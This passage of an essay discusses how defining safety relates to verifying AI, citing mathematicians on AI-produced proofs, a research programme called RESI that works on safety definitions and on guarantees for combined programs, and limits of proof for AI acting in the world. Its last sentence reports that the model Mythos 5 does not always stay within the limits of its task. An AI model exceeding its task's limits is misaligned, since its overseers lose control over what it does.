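Mathematicians face a similar question. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists declared that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, in a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that proving a hard theorem used to settle, more or less, whether the work mattered. Now that machines can produce proofs on demand, people have to decide openly which questions are worth asking. AI can help them explore the options, but in Braverman's view it can't decide what matters to people.

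This carries over to safety only in part. Deciding which risks people should accept is the kind of choice Braverman describes, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want society to make it through collective deliberation. But people can check whether a definition of harm covers a particular poisoning, and reject the definition if it doesn't. A poor choice also does more harm here, because a bad definition of safety can lead people to deploy a dangerous system, whereas an uninteresting theorem only wastes some time.

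RESI makes definitions a large part of its programme, but doesn't expect to finish them before building anything. In cryptography, researchers sometimes found the right concept by building a new protocol, and sometimes learned from an impossibility result that they had to restate the problem. RESI also aims to find out when guarantees still hold after programs are combined. For example, two programs may each provably never reveal a whole password, but if one reveals the first half and the other reveals the second, the password is public. RESI plans to use AI agents throughout this research, including to stress-test its definitions.

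Definitions are probably now the main difficulty in verifying ordinary software, where the model of the world is good and programmers can rewrite code until the proof succeeds. Verifying AI that acts in the world also requires a good enough world model and a system that actually meets its specification. Mythos 5, for example, does not always stay within the limits of its task, so no prover, however capable, could have shown that it does.
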